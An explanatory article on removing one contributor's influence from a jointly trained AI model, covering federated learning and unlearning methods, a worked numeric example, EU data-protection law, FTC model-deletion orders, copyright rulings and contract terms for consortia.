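# Withdrawing a contributor's influence from a jointly trained AI model

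## How one party's data becomes part of a shared model

Companies, hospitals and publishers sometimes train an AI model together because none of them has enough data alone. Suppose five banks do this to detect fraudulent payments. Two years later, a competitor buys one of the banks, withdraws it from the project and asks for its contribution back. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time to fit the examples. All five banks' records helped set the same numbers, so the other banks can't separate out one bank's contribution and return it as they could a set of files.

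A withdrawal is a demand that a party's contribution stop shaping the shared model, together with the steps the other parties take to meet it. Some withdrawals require little more than detaching a component, while others would require retraining the whole model. The work required depends mostly on how the parties trained the model together and what each party holds afterwards.

### Three ways of training together

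In the simplest arrangement, contributors pool their data by giving copies to one developer, who trains the model on all of it. The developer then holds both the copies and the model, so it has what it needs to train again. Each contributor keeps its originals but can no longer see what happens to the copies. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard practice for language models. Developers have to decide once which sources to include, and they have little ability to remove a source's effect later.

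Federated learning trains a shared model without moving the contributors' data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for mobile phones, whose owners' messages and photographs were too private or too bulky to upload. Each contributor trains the shared model on its own data for a while, then sends only the resulting change in the parameters, called an update, to a coordinator, which may be a server or an organisation. The coordinator combines the updates and sends back the new shared model.

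Joint training appeals to hospitals because they cannot easily pool their data. The total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many separate health systems (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) lists some uses of joint training so far: predicting the next word in Google's phone keyboard, predicting how much oxygen Covid-19 patients will need, and predicting loan defaults.

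In federated learning, each contributor holds its own data and the coordinator holds the shared model. Every contributor that took part in a round also received a copy of the model as it stood then, which matters when someone asks for a contribution to be removed. Whether anyone still has the individual updates depends on whether the coordinator stores them. McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral", since the coordinator has no reason to keep them after applying them. This advice is good for privacy, but a coordinator that followed it has no record of what a departing contributor sent.

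Each contributor can also train a separate part of the model. In FlexOlmo, a language model built by Shi and colleagues, every data owner starts from the same public model, freezes it, and trains an added expert module on its own data alone. The owner contributes the module but keeps the data. The final model consists of the public model and these modules, each of which comes from one known owner and can be removed later.

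Who can retrain the model depends on which of the three arrangements was used. A developer with pooled data can do it alone, but nobody in a federated project can, because the coordinator has no data and each contributor has only its own. Even if everyone is willing to help, retraining may no longer be possible, because contributors with little storage may delete their data at any time after training, as Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022) point out in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*.

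### Federated averaging

Most problems with withdrawal arise in federated learning. Its basic method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. The algorithm runs in rounds of four steps each.

1. The coordinator chooses the contributors for round $t$, often a random fraction of them, and sends each one the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen contributor $k$ trains from that starting point on its own data. It splits its examples into small batches, and for each batch $b$ it moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the model's error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. Here $\ell$ is the error, $\nabla \ell$ its slope with respect to the parameters, and $\eta$ the size of the step. A contributor may go through its data several times.
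3. Each contributor sends back its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, or, which comes to the same thing, its update $\Delta_t^k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
4. The coordinator averages the results, giving each contributor a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_t^k$$

In the formula, $K$ is the number of contributors in the round, $n_k$ is the number of examples contributor $k$ has, and $n$ is the total number of examples they all have. The coordinator then sends out $w_{t+1}$ and the next round begins.

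Averaging two neural networks often does not produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a much lower error on the full dataset than either model alone. Federated averaging therefore gives all participants the same starting parameters in each round.

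That common starting point also makes withdrawal hard, because from the second round on it contains something from everyone who took part before. Each contributor's later updates depend on what all the others sent earlier, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) call a "forward coupling" of information in *Federated Unlearning*. A party's data can thus shape updates that other parties compute.

### What influence is, and what it would mean to remove it

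A contributor's influence is the difference between the actual model and the retrained reference, which is the model that would have resulted without that contributor. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) makes this precise for any part of a training set by comparing the errors of two models on a test example, one trained on everything and the other trained by the same procedure with that part left out. The definition applies even when retraining is impractical. Retraining without each example in turn usually takes too much computation, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, and much research goes into estimating the result without retraining.

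*Federated Unlearning*, a survey by Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), compares image classifiers trained for 100 rounds with and without one contributor. It reports each model's accuracy on test images that no contributor had used and on the contributor's own training images. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of pictures in a hundred categories, accuracy on the test images was nearly the same, at 78.7% with the contributor and 79.4% without. On the contributor's own images, it was 87.0% with the contributor and 76.8% without. The gap on the contributor's images was larger for a set of bird photographs, at 99.5% against 68.0%. A contributor can therefore have a strong effect on a model that ordinary accuracy tests would miss.

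Training involves chance, in the choice of contributors for each round and in the order of the examples, and Wu and colleagues observe that even two retrainings from scratch may produce different models. Strictly speaking, the retrained reference is therefore a range of models, some more probable than others, and a removal method has to match that range. The literature on "federated unlearning", the removal of influence from federated models, offers three standards.

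Exact removal produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the contributor would. Approximate removal aims to produce a model close to a retrained one, but offers no proof of how close it is. Certified removal provides a proven limit on how well anyone could distinguish its result from a retrained model.

The terms "exact" and "approximate" need some care in a contract or a supplier's brochure. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) classes removal with a proven bound as approximate, so a method described as approximate may or may not come with a guarantee. Exact removal can cover the model alone or, as *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) defines it, also the records that the coordinator saved during training. The wider definition seems better to ask for, since removal would be incomplete if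 the coordinator kept an archive of the leaver's updates.

### A worked example with three contributors

A model with a single parameter shows why removal is difficult. Contributors A, B and C jointly train one number, which starts at 0. A's target for the number is 0, B's is 3 and C's is 9. In each round, every contributor moves the number halfway to their own target, which stands in for local training. The coordinator then averages the three moves with equal weight.

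| | A's move | B's move | C's move | Number after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, round 1 | 0 | +1.5 | +4.5 | 2 |
| All three, round 2 | −1 | +0.5 | +3.5 | 3 |
| Without C, round 1 | 0 | +1.5 | | 0.75 |
| Without C, round 2 | −0.375 | +1.125 | | 1.125 |

After two rounds the shared model is 3 and the retrained reference is 1.125, so C's influence is the difference, 1.875. Leaving out A instead gives A an influence of −1.5, and leaving out B gives B −0.375. The three influences add up to zero although the model is 3, so a party's influence is not a separate share of the model that it could take back. It depends on which other parties take part. Two hospitals with nearly identical records might each have little influence, because the other supplies the same information, yet the model could change a great deal if both left.

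Now C withdraws. The coordinator has kept all six moves and wants to avoid retraining. Wu and colleagues describe the two obvious shortcuts.

One shortcut is to subtract C's share of the stored updates. C's updates were 4.5 and 3.5, for a total of 8, and averaging reduced their effect to a third of that, or 2.67. Subtracting 2.67 from 3 leaves 0.33. The other shortcut is to replay the training with only the stored updates of A and B. Their average was 0.75 in round one and −0.25 in round two, so the number ends at 0.5.

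Neither result is 1.125. The second shortcut's error comes from round two. In round one, the replay gives 0.75, the same as retraining, because everyone started from a number that C had not yet affected. In round two, A and B started from 2, a number that C had already changed. A, who wants 0, pulled it down by 1, but would have pulled it down by only 0.375 from 0.75. B pushed it up by 0.5, but would have pushed it up by 1.125 from 0.75. Both stored moves are therefore partly reactions to C's influence. The replay removes C's moves but keeps those reactions, so the final number is too low.

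Subtraction also relies on the stale moves of A and B. It has a smaller fault too, because it continues to divide by three, as if C had stayed in the project and sent zeros. If C had actually sent zeros in both rounds, the number would have ended at 0.83, so the stale moves account for most of the gap between 0.33 and 1.125. Wu and colleagues still prefer subtraction, because replaying with one party fewer enlarges everyone else's steps even when the departing party had sent almost nothing. They then repair the result with further training.

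Both methods get worse with more rounds. After ten, the full model is at almost exactly 4 and the retrained reference is at 1.5. Subtraction gives −5.7 and the replay gives −8.5, both well outside the range of the parties' targets. Near 4, the parties' moves cancel because A and B pull the model down by 2 and 0.5 while C pushes it up by 2.5. Each further round adds more downward moves from A and B to the record, and once C's moves are removed, nothing offsets them. Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that the necessary correction grows with the number of rounds after the first change. Real training may not drift this badly, because its steps usually shrink as it proceeds.

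Liu and colleagues tested the replay on real models with 20 contributors. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, the replay took 0.13 seconds and retraining took 50 minutes, but the replayed model classified 40.8% of test images correctly, against about 57% for the retrained one. The loss was smaller on a set of shopping records, where the replay reached 91.3% and retraining 94.9%. The coordinator had kept the updates from only every second round. But Liu and colleagues' own method, in which the remaining contributors recompute the direction of those same stored updates, reached 56.2% on CIFAR-10, so the missing rounds cannot explain much of the lost accuracy.

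### Why contributors leave, and why deleting the data is not enough

Privacy is the reason technical papers give most often for removing a contributor's influence. People may withdraw consent to the use of their records, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give them a right to erasure. Shi and colleagues also mention organisations that must be able to remove data from a model once their rights to use it expire. Liu and colleagues list faulty training data as another reason, including data that an attacker has manipulated, that is out of date, or that is found after training to be wrong. In such cases the remaining contributors may want the removal, and the party that supplied the data may be unwilling to help.

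Disputes and rivalry get less attention in this literature, but either could lead a company to withdraw. Partners might fall out over money or who controls the model. A contributor might also be bought, like the bank at the beginning, by a company that would rather not improve its competitors' product.

What counts as a successful withdrawal depends on the motive. Someone who leaves for privacy wants nobody to be able to use the model to find out whose records went into it, and the gap that Romandini and colleagues measured on a contributor's own images is the kind of trace that would worry them. Someone who leaves out of rivalry wants the others to lose an advantage, but would have gained almost nothing in the same experiments, because the models did about equally well on the general test with and without the departing contributor. Parties that discover bad data want to remove its harmful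 effects, and may not care about a faint trace that does no harm.

Whatever the motive, people tend to ask first for the data to be deleted, but deletion does not change the trained model, because its parameters have already been calculated. If C wipes the number 9 from its disk, the shared model stays at 3. *FedUP* (2026) and Ng and colleagues both point out that erasing stored training data leaves its influence on the model intact. In federated learning, the request can achieve even less, because the coordinator never had the data and can truthfully report that it holds none.

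Leaving the federation does not reliably remove a contributor's influence either. Romandini and colleagues simulated a federation of 500 contributors, 4% of whom trained in each round, and had one contributor leave at round 50 of 100. When the contributors' data were alike, the model continued through the last round to make better predictions on the leaver's data than a model that had never included the leaver. When the data differed strongly between contributors, this difference disappeared within a few rounds. A coordinator that cannot see the data will find it hard to know in advance which case applies.

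Deleting data early can interfere with removing a contributor's influence and with checking that the removal worked. Retraining requires the remaining contributors' data, and a comparison like the one Romandini and colleagues made requires the departing contributor's data. A contributor that wants evidence of its removal therefore has reason to keep a copy of its records until someone has run the comparison, unless the law or a licence requires it to destroy them sooner.

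## What a withdrawing party can demand under law and licences

A contributor that decides to leave may want far more than it can insist on. Its possible demands range from a promise about the next training run to the end of the model itself. In order of how much they disturb the shared model, they are:

1. Stop future use. The others train nothing new on the contribution.
2. Delete the data. Whoever holds copies of the records erases them, along with any stored updates calculated from them.
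3. Block certain outputs. The operator adds a filter that keeps users from getting, say, a named patient's details. The parameters stay as they were.
4. Remove the influence. The operator changes the model until it matches the retrained reference or comes close to it.
5. Destroy the model. The operator erases the parameters, and everyone else's contribution goes with them.

No legal ground clearly entitles a contributor to have its influence removed from a model, although most technical work on withdrawal is about doing this. Regulators have tended to order either less than that, such as deleting the data, or more, such as destroying the model. Some of the strongest powers belong only to regulators, so a contributor can ask a regulator to use them but cannot use them itself.

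| Legal ground | Who can use it | How far it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of consent (EU) | The person the data describe | Stopping future use and deleting the data; the model only if personal data remain in it |
| Unlawful training on personal data (EU) | That person, and the data protection authority | Up to destroying the model, if the authority finds that proportionate |
| Deceptive or unfair data practices (US) | The Federal Trade Commission | Destroying the model in many orders from 2019 to early 2025; no deletion in the OkCupid order of 2026 |
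| Open licence | The licensor | Nothing, while the user keeps to the terms |
| Fixed-term licence | The licensor | Stopping new training after expiry; more only if the contract provides for it or the model contains a copy |
| Copyright infringement | The rights holder | Blocking outputs; possibly the model, if a court treats it as containing a copy |

### Consent and erasure under the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure belongs to the individuals whom the records describe, so a bank or hospital that leaves a joint project cannot claim erasure in its own name. It can pass on requests from its customers or patients. If the developer handled the data purely on its behalf, it may also have its own claim under Article 28, which requires the developer to delete or return the personal data, as the contributor chooses, when the service ends.

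Partners in a joint project will often share responsibility for the personal data used in it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives an example in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Two organisations decide together to build a model, and one collects the data while the other does the training. The EDPB considers both responsible for the personal data, so a person can ask either one to erase their data, whatever the two have agreed between themselves.

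Under Article 7(3), people may withdraw consent at any time, and doing so must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a patient consented in 2024, a hospital trained on her scans in 2025 and she withdrew in 2026, the training remains lawful. She can require the hospital to stop further processing based on her consent and, under Article 17, to erase her data if it has no other legal ground for keeping them. Article 17 also applies when the data are no longer needed, when the person has successfully objected to their use, or when the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include legal duties to keep records and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. A hospital that must keep medical files for a fixed number of years cannot erase them because a patient has left an AI project, but it can stop training on them.

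Whether erasure extends to the trained model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The main guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the request of the Irish data protection authority. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set and that queries could produce such data, by accident or on purpose. A model is not automatically anonymous because it consists only of numbers. The authorities have to judge each case individually, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

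If a model passes this test, the GDPR does not apply to it and withdrawing consent does not affect it. If it fails, its parameters contain personal data, so a right to erasure seems to cover them too.

Even then, erasure is narrower than removing influence. In the earlier example with three contributors, the shared number ended at 3. Someone who saw only the 3 could not work out that C's target was 9, so the model would reveal nothing about C, even though C had moved it by 1.875. A model can likewise stop revealing anything about a patient and still make better predictions because of her scans. Privacy law protects her from the disclosure but hardly covers the better predictions, which are what a hospital or bank leaving over a commercial dispute would care about.

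### When the training was unlawful

The GDPR allows stronger remedies when the developer had no right to use the data. An authority that finds an infringement can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing, or order the erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that part cannot be erased, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, according to the EDPB (2024). It can order erasure even if no one affected has requested it.

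Such an order must be proportionate. The authority may weigh the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of personal data involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider what the developer could do instead, such as retraining, the Board's example.

Suppose one of the five banks had no legal basis for putting its customers' records into the fraud model. If the banks could retrain on the other four banks' records, they would have a good argument against destroying the model. If they had deleted their training data, they would lose that argument, though they could still argue that destruction would be disproportionate, and the authority might settle for a fine. The ability to retrain therefore matters legally as well as technically, even for contributors who did nothing wrong.

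The opinion covers three situations that can follow unlawful training. In one, the developer keeps using a model that contains personal data, and the unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too. In another, a different company deploys the model. That company must make its own appropriate check, looking at where the data came from and whether a court or authority has already found an infringement. The developer may also have to notify the company of an erasure.

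The remaining situation is more favourable to developers. If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, provided that this involves no personal data. The Board considers that the earlier breach should not then affect that operation. The developer may still be fined for the breach, but it can keep the model and any commercial advantage the data gave it. This may satisfy someone who only wants privacy, but it may not satisfy a company whose customers' data improved a competitor's product.

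Developers can also offer more than the law demands. The Board lists several measures that may help a developer justify training without consent, including a waiting period between collecting data and using them, an unconditional opt-out before training, and erasure even where Article 17 does not require it. It also lists a channel for people to report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the developer can repeat the result and test unlearning methods. A withdrawing party may therefore find a broader promise in what the developer has published about its own practice than in the regulation.

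### Changes to EU law in 2025 and 2026

The right to withdraw consent helps only people whose consent was the legal basis for using their data, such as patients whose hospital asked for permission. Developers that collect data from the web, such as old forum posts for a language model, usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own interest against the rights of the people whose data they collect. The Board accepts in its web scraping guidelines (adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026) that consent is most probably not available for such collection, because the developer has no contact with the people concerned. They can object under Article 21, but a developer may refuse if it shows compelling grounds that override their interests.

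According to the guidelines, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current technology. The Board gives the most detail on sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, that a developer collected by accident. It expects the developer to delete such data from its datasets as soon as it identifies them. If they appear in the model's output, the developer should immediately prevent this, for instance with better filters. The Board adds that in "the longer term", unlearning algorithms may become an alternative to filters or retraining if they can "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model".

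The word "guarantee" sets a high standard. Approximate removal would struggle to meet it because it comes without proof. Exact removal is the most likely to meet it, and certified removal perhaps could too, although a proven limit on what remains is not quite the same as deletion. For now, a person who complains that a model reveals sensitive data about them can expect the first remedy to be a filter.

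On the same day, the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover the distinction between anonymous and personal data. Much of this depends on that distinction. Data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person.

Larger changes may come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. On 21 October, the member states' governments set out their negotiating position on its data provisions in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, they want a new article stating that developers may process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already do so, but the practice is legally contested. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027,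 and the text could change considerably before it becomes law.

If the article passes, fewer developers will have reason to ask for consent, so fewer people will have given consent that they can withdraw. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments would leave the definition of personal data unchanged. A person could then presumably still argue that a model contains their data.

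### Model deletion orders in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles much of the enforcement by acting against unfair and deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. For several years it went straight to the strongest remedy, model deletion, also known as algorithmic disgorgement. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article, covers this history.

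The FTC first ordered model deletion in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica. The company had harvested Facebook users' data while falsely telling them that it collected nothing identifiable, and had used the data to train ad-targeting algorithms. The FTC ordered it to destroy the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", derived even partly from that data.

The FTC's case against Everalbum followed in 2021. The company ran a photo storage app and had trained face recognition on its users' pictures. The FTC accused it of misleading users about whether they could control this, and of keeping photographs that users thought they had deleted by deactivating their accounts. The settlement covered the face recognition models as well as the pictures, as Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement* describes.

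The FTC obtained similar orders against the company formerly called Weight Watchers in 2022, over children's data, and against the camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo in 2023. In 2024 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models derived from its customers' images. Ring's order contained an exception for deletion that was "technically infeasible", which a company with a thoroughly blended model might well invoke. The FTC sometimes asked for less. Its 2023 order against Amazon, which had kept recordings of children speaking to its Alexa devices, barred the company from using deleted recordings to build or improve models but let it keep the models it had already trained.

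All this rested on settlements. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no company had challenged the FTC's authority to demand model deletion, no court had ruled on the remedy, and no statute specifically addressed it. A contributor also cannot bring a case on the FTC's behalf. It can complain to the agency, but the agency chooses the cases and the remedies, and those choices can change with its leadership.

They appear to have changed by 2026. On 30 March, the day the FTC announced its settlement with the dating site OkCupid, commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that no option had been ruled out, but that a remedy had to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported his remarks in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* and noted that the OkCupid order required no deletion of any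 data. The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy had not required any either.

### The OkCupid photographs

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the facial recognition company Clarifai, was looking for training data and wrote to Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of OkCupid, that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photographs, along with location and demographic data. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the companies made no formal agreement and set no limits on how Clarifai could use the data. OkCupid did not notify users or give them a chance to refuse, although its privacy policy ruled out this kind of sharing.

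The FTC began investigating after a *New York Times* article in 2019, and reached a settlement almost seven years later. OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, agreed not to misrepresent their data practices. The order lasts 20 years and carries no fine, since the FTC has no power to impose one for violations of this type. It requires ten years of recordkeeping and reports to the FTC, according to HaystackID's *FTC's OkCupid Action Reframes AI Training Data as a Consumer Protection Issue*. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order lacks the continuing compliance programmes and duties to notify people that many earlier orders included.

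The order bound the companies that had given the photographs away, not Clarifai, which held the photographs and the models. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, but it deleted both. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data, in a document that Reuters saw. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared the data with third parties.

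These two statements do not carry the same weight. As Reuters describes it, the certificate to the FTC was about the data. The only evidence given here that the models were deleted is a congressional office's account of what Clarifai told it. Outsiders can confirm that Clarifai made both statements, but cannot confirm from them that no copy of the photographs or models survives.

Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use. The Next Web adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the models still exist elsewhere, through licences to other companies or in models derived from them. A developer can derive a model by starting from an earlier one's parameters or by using an earlier model to label new pictures. It is unclear whether Clarifai counted such models among those "trained on the data". Since the photographs and the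 models have supposedly been deleted, an outside expert could no longer compare them.

Clarifai reports that it destroyed its models, a better outcome for the people in the photographs than the order required. But this came about twelve years after the transfer, and deletion could not undo any benefit, in customers or know-how, that Clarifai had gained from the photographs in the meantime.

### The argument over destroying models

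Wilf-Townsend sees strengths in model deletion, because erasing only the training data leaves a model that can still do harm. Google researchers, for example, extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text verbatim from ChatGPT. A model trained on one group's data can also be used to infer the health or political views of people who are not in the data.

Model deletion also deters companies from taking data unlawfully. They normally want the data to build something, so they lose little if they must delete the data but can keep the product. A large enough fine could deter them equally well, but unlike deletion, it requires someone to calculate an amount. It is hard to know how large the fine must be, and courts often struggle to put a price on a loss of privacy.

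He objects that the remedy can be wildly out of proportion. The usual FTC wording covers any model trained "in whole or in part" on the offending data, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. He imagines that training on Shakespeare turned out to be unlawful. The complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of its data. The model would write software and translate documents almost as well without him, yet the rule would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model.

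Wilf-Townsend argues that calling model deletion "disgorgement" does not justify it, because real disgorgement takes away only the profit that came from the wrong. Deletion was easier to justify in Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, where the models seem to have owed much or all of their value to the tainted data. He also worries that plaintiffs with small claims could use private lawsuits to threaten a company's most valuable asset. The company may then pay far more than the claim is worth, and others may decide not to build useful tools. He would have courts consider how culpable the defendant was, how much each side and the public would suffer, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

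That seems right especially for jointly trained models, where destroying the model punishes contributors who did nothing wrong. If one of the five banks had supplied its records unlawfully, the other four would lose their fraud detection too. But the unlawful share might well be a fifth of the data, far more than Shakespeare's share of GPT-4's training data. A court would then want to know how much of the model's value came from that fifth, and there may be no single answer, since a bank's influence depends on which other banks take part.

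If proportionality is the rule, a developer that took a little from each of a million sources could truthfully tell each one that its share was too small to justify destroying anything. For the rule to deter anyone, courts would have to consider such claims together or rely on damages and fines. A demand to destroy the whole model also looks excessive if the developer can easily detach one contributor's part, which is a more modest demand.

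### Licences that end and licences that do not

Publishers, archives and software authors usually contribute under a licence, and what they can demand depends first on whether that licence can end. Common open licences are irrevocable by their own terms, including the Creative Commons licences that many authors use for texts and pictures and the Apache licence for software. An author can stop offering a work under such a licence, but anyone who already has a copy may keep using it and passing it on if they follow the terms. Someone who breaks the terms, for instance by leaving out a required credit, can lose the permission. Otherwise the contributor cannot even insist that future use stop.

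This applies to modules and whole models as well as to data. If a hospital publishes an expert module under an irrevocable licence, its partners may choose to detach the module, but the hospital can no longer require them to.

A fixed-term data deal lets the contributor demand more, though often less than it expects. Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive to a developer for three years. In the fourth year, the developer can no longer copy the archive into a new training run, and a normal contract will require it to delete its copies. But the developer may still be running a model it trained in the second year. If the contract doesn't say what happens to that model, the newspaper has to show that keeping or running it itself requires permission. The natural argument under copyright law is that the model contains a copy of the archive.

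### Whether a model contains a copy

Two European courts gave different answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of parameters, could in principle be an infringing copy. But the judge held that Stable Diffusion's parameters were not one, because they did not store Getty's photographs and never had, even though the model was exposed to them in training. The judge later gave Getty permission to take the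 point to the Court of Appeal.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT produced largely word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were present in the model and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though they existed there only as numerical values spread over many parameters. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court did not extend this exception to lyrics that a model has memorised. The judgment was open to appeal.

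The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the facts and the legal claims differed. GEMA could show that the model reproduced particular texts, while the London judge found, on the evidence before her, that the model stored no pictures. Getty's claim also depended on rules about importing infringing copies. A contributor that wants to rely on the Munich reasoning therefore needs evidence of memorisation, preferably passages of its own work that the model produces in answer to ordinary requests. A publisher of widely quoted texts may be able to get this evidence, but a bank whose transaction records only made a fraud score slightly more accurate probably can't, and copyright would not protect most of its records anyway.

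Even a contributor that succeeds gets less than the full removal of its influence. If the lyrics in the parameters infringe, the operator has to stop keeping them there, and filtering the output might not be enough. This comes closer than most legal grounds to a duty to change the model, but the duty would cover only nine sets of lyrics, not whatever the model learned from them about rhyme or German grammar.

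American law could in theory go further. The Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of items that can be used to make infringing copies. The *New York Times* relied on this provision when it asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models containing its articles. Wilf-Townsend stresses that the provision permits destruction but does not require it. The judge would first consider whether money could compensate for the harm, which side would suffer more and what the public interest requires. The developer of a popular model with many lawful uses would have strong arguments against destruction.

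### Retiring a model by agreement

Parties can also agree in a settlement to remedies that no court has ordered. Most such settlements include only the milder remedies. For example, when Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, it also agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but it did not agree to destroy any models.

Warner Music obtained more from Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. The two settled their copyright dispute in November 2025 and became partners. Suno was to launch new models in 2026, trained under licence, and to "deprecate", or phase out, its existing ones. Withdrawing the old models from service goes further than ending future training, but the announced terms did not promise that Suno would erase their parameters. Because the old models would be retired only once the new ones launched, Suno would never be without a product and largely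 controlled the date.

Suno's customers can see whether an old model is still on the list of available versions, but not whether the company still has it on a server or used songs from it to train the new model. A contributor that wants to rule out both has to ask for that before training starts or in the settlement, when it can still offer to drop its lawsuit in return.

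## Writing the terms of leaving before training starts

A contributor will usually need a contract that requires its influence to be removed if it leaves. Before training starts, none of the five banks knows whether it will leave or stay, so each has reason to want terms that are fair to both sides. They can also still choose a way of training that makes leaving easier. Once the fraud model is running, they may find that they have promised a removal that nobody can carry out at a reasonable cost.

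### Five drug companies train one model

In the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, for example, nine competing drug companies with valuable secrets train models together using technology from Apheris, a company in Berlin. The models are meant to predict how a drug candidate fits into its target protein. The main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have thousands of relevant structures in their own databases, as Apheris' chief executive Robin Röhm pointed out in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

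Five companies took part in the network's first project. Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson in October 2025, according to Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (2025). They started with OpenFold3, a public model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on new examples. Apheris' *alphafold is running out of data* gives the total as 20,167 private structures, none of which left its owner's computers.

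Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the companies did this. Each ran 16 powerful graphics processors (GPUs) for nearly a month, and the coordinator combined their updates after every ten training steps. No company could start the next round until all had finished, so one slow or stopped system delayed everyone. Apheris chose this method mainly to keep faster companies from influencing the model more than slower ones. The project took less than ten weeks from the first joint training run to the finished model.

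The companies tested the model on 1,056 private structures held back from training. They chose these from projects unlikely to appear in another company's training data, according to 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese account of the results. The two measures are how often the model accurately predicts the contact area between protein and drug molecule, and how often it places the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position.

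| Model | Accurate contact area | Correct position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| The five companies' model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Apheris advertises a lead of 11 percentage points on both measures, but the figures show about 11 on the first and 10 on the second. The gain seems to come from the private data. 网易 reports that a control model the team trained on recent public structures alone did clearly worse. But the companies did not use a public benchmark or compare their model with the newest systems, so its rank among current models is uncertain.

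The joint model also beat every model that a single company had fine-tuned on its own data, which shows why a company would join. To price a withdrawal, the members would want to know how well a model trained by any four of them performs. A consortium could measure this in a small pilot by leaving out each member in turn, before anyone has a reason to dispute the answer.

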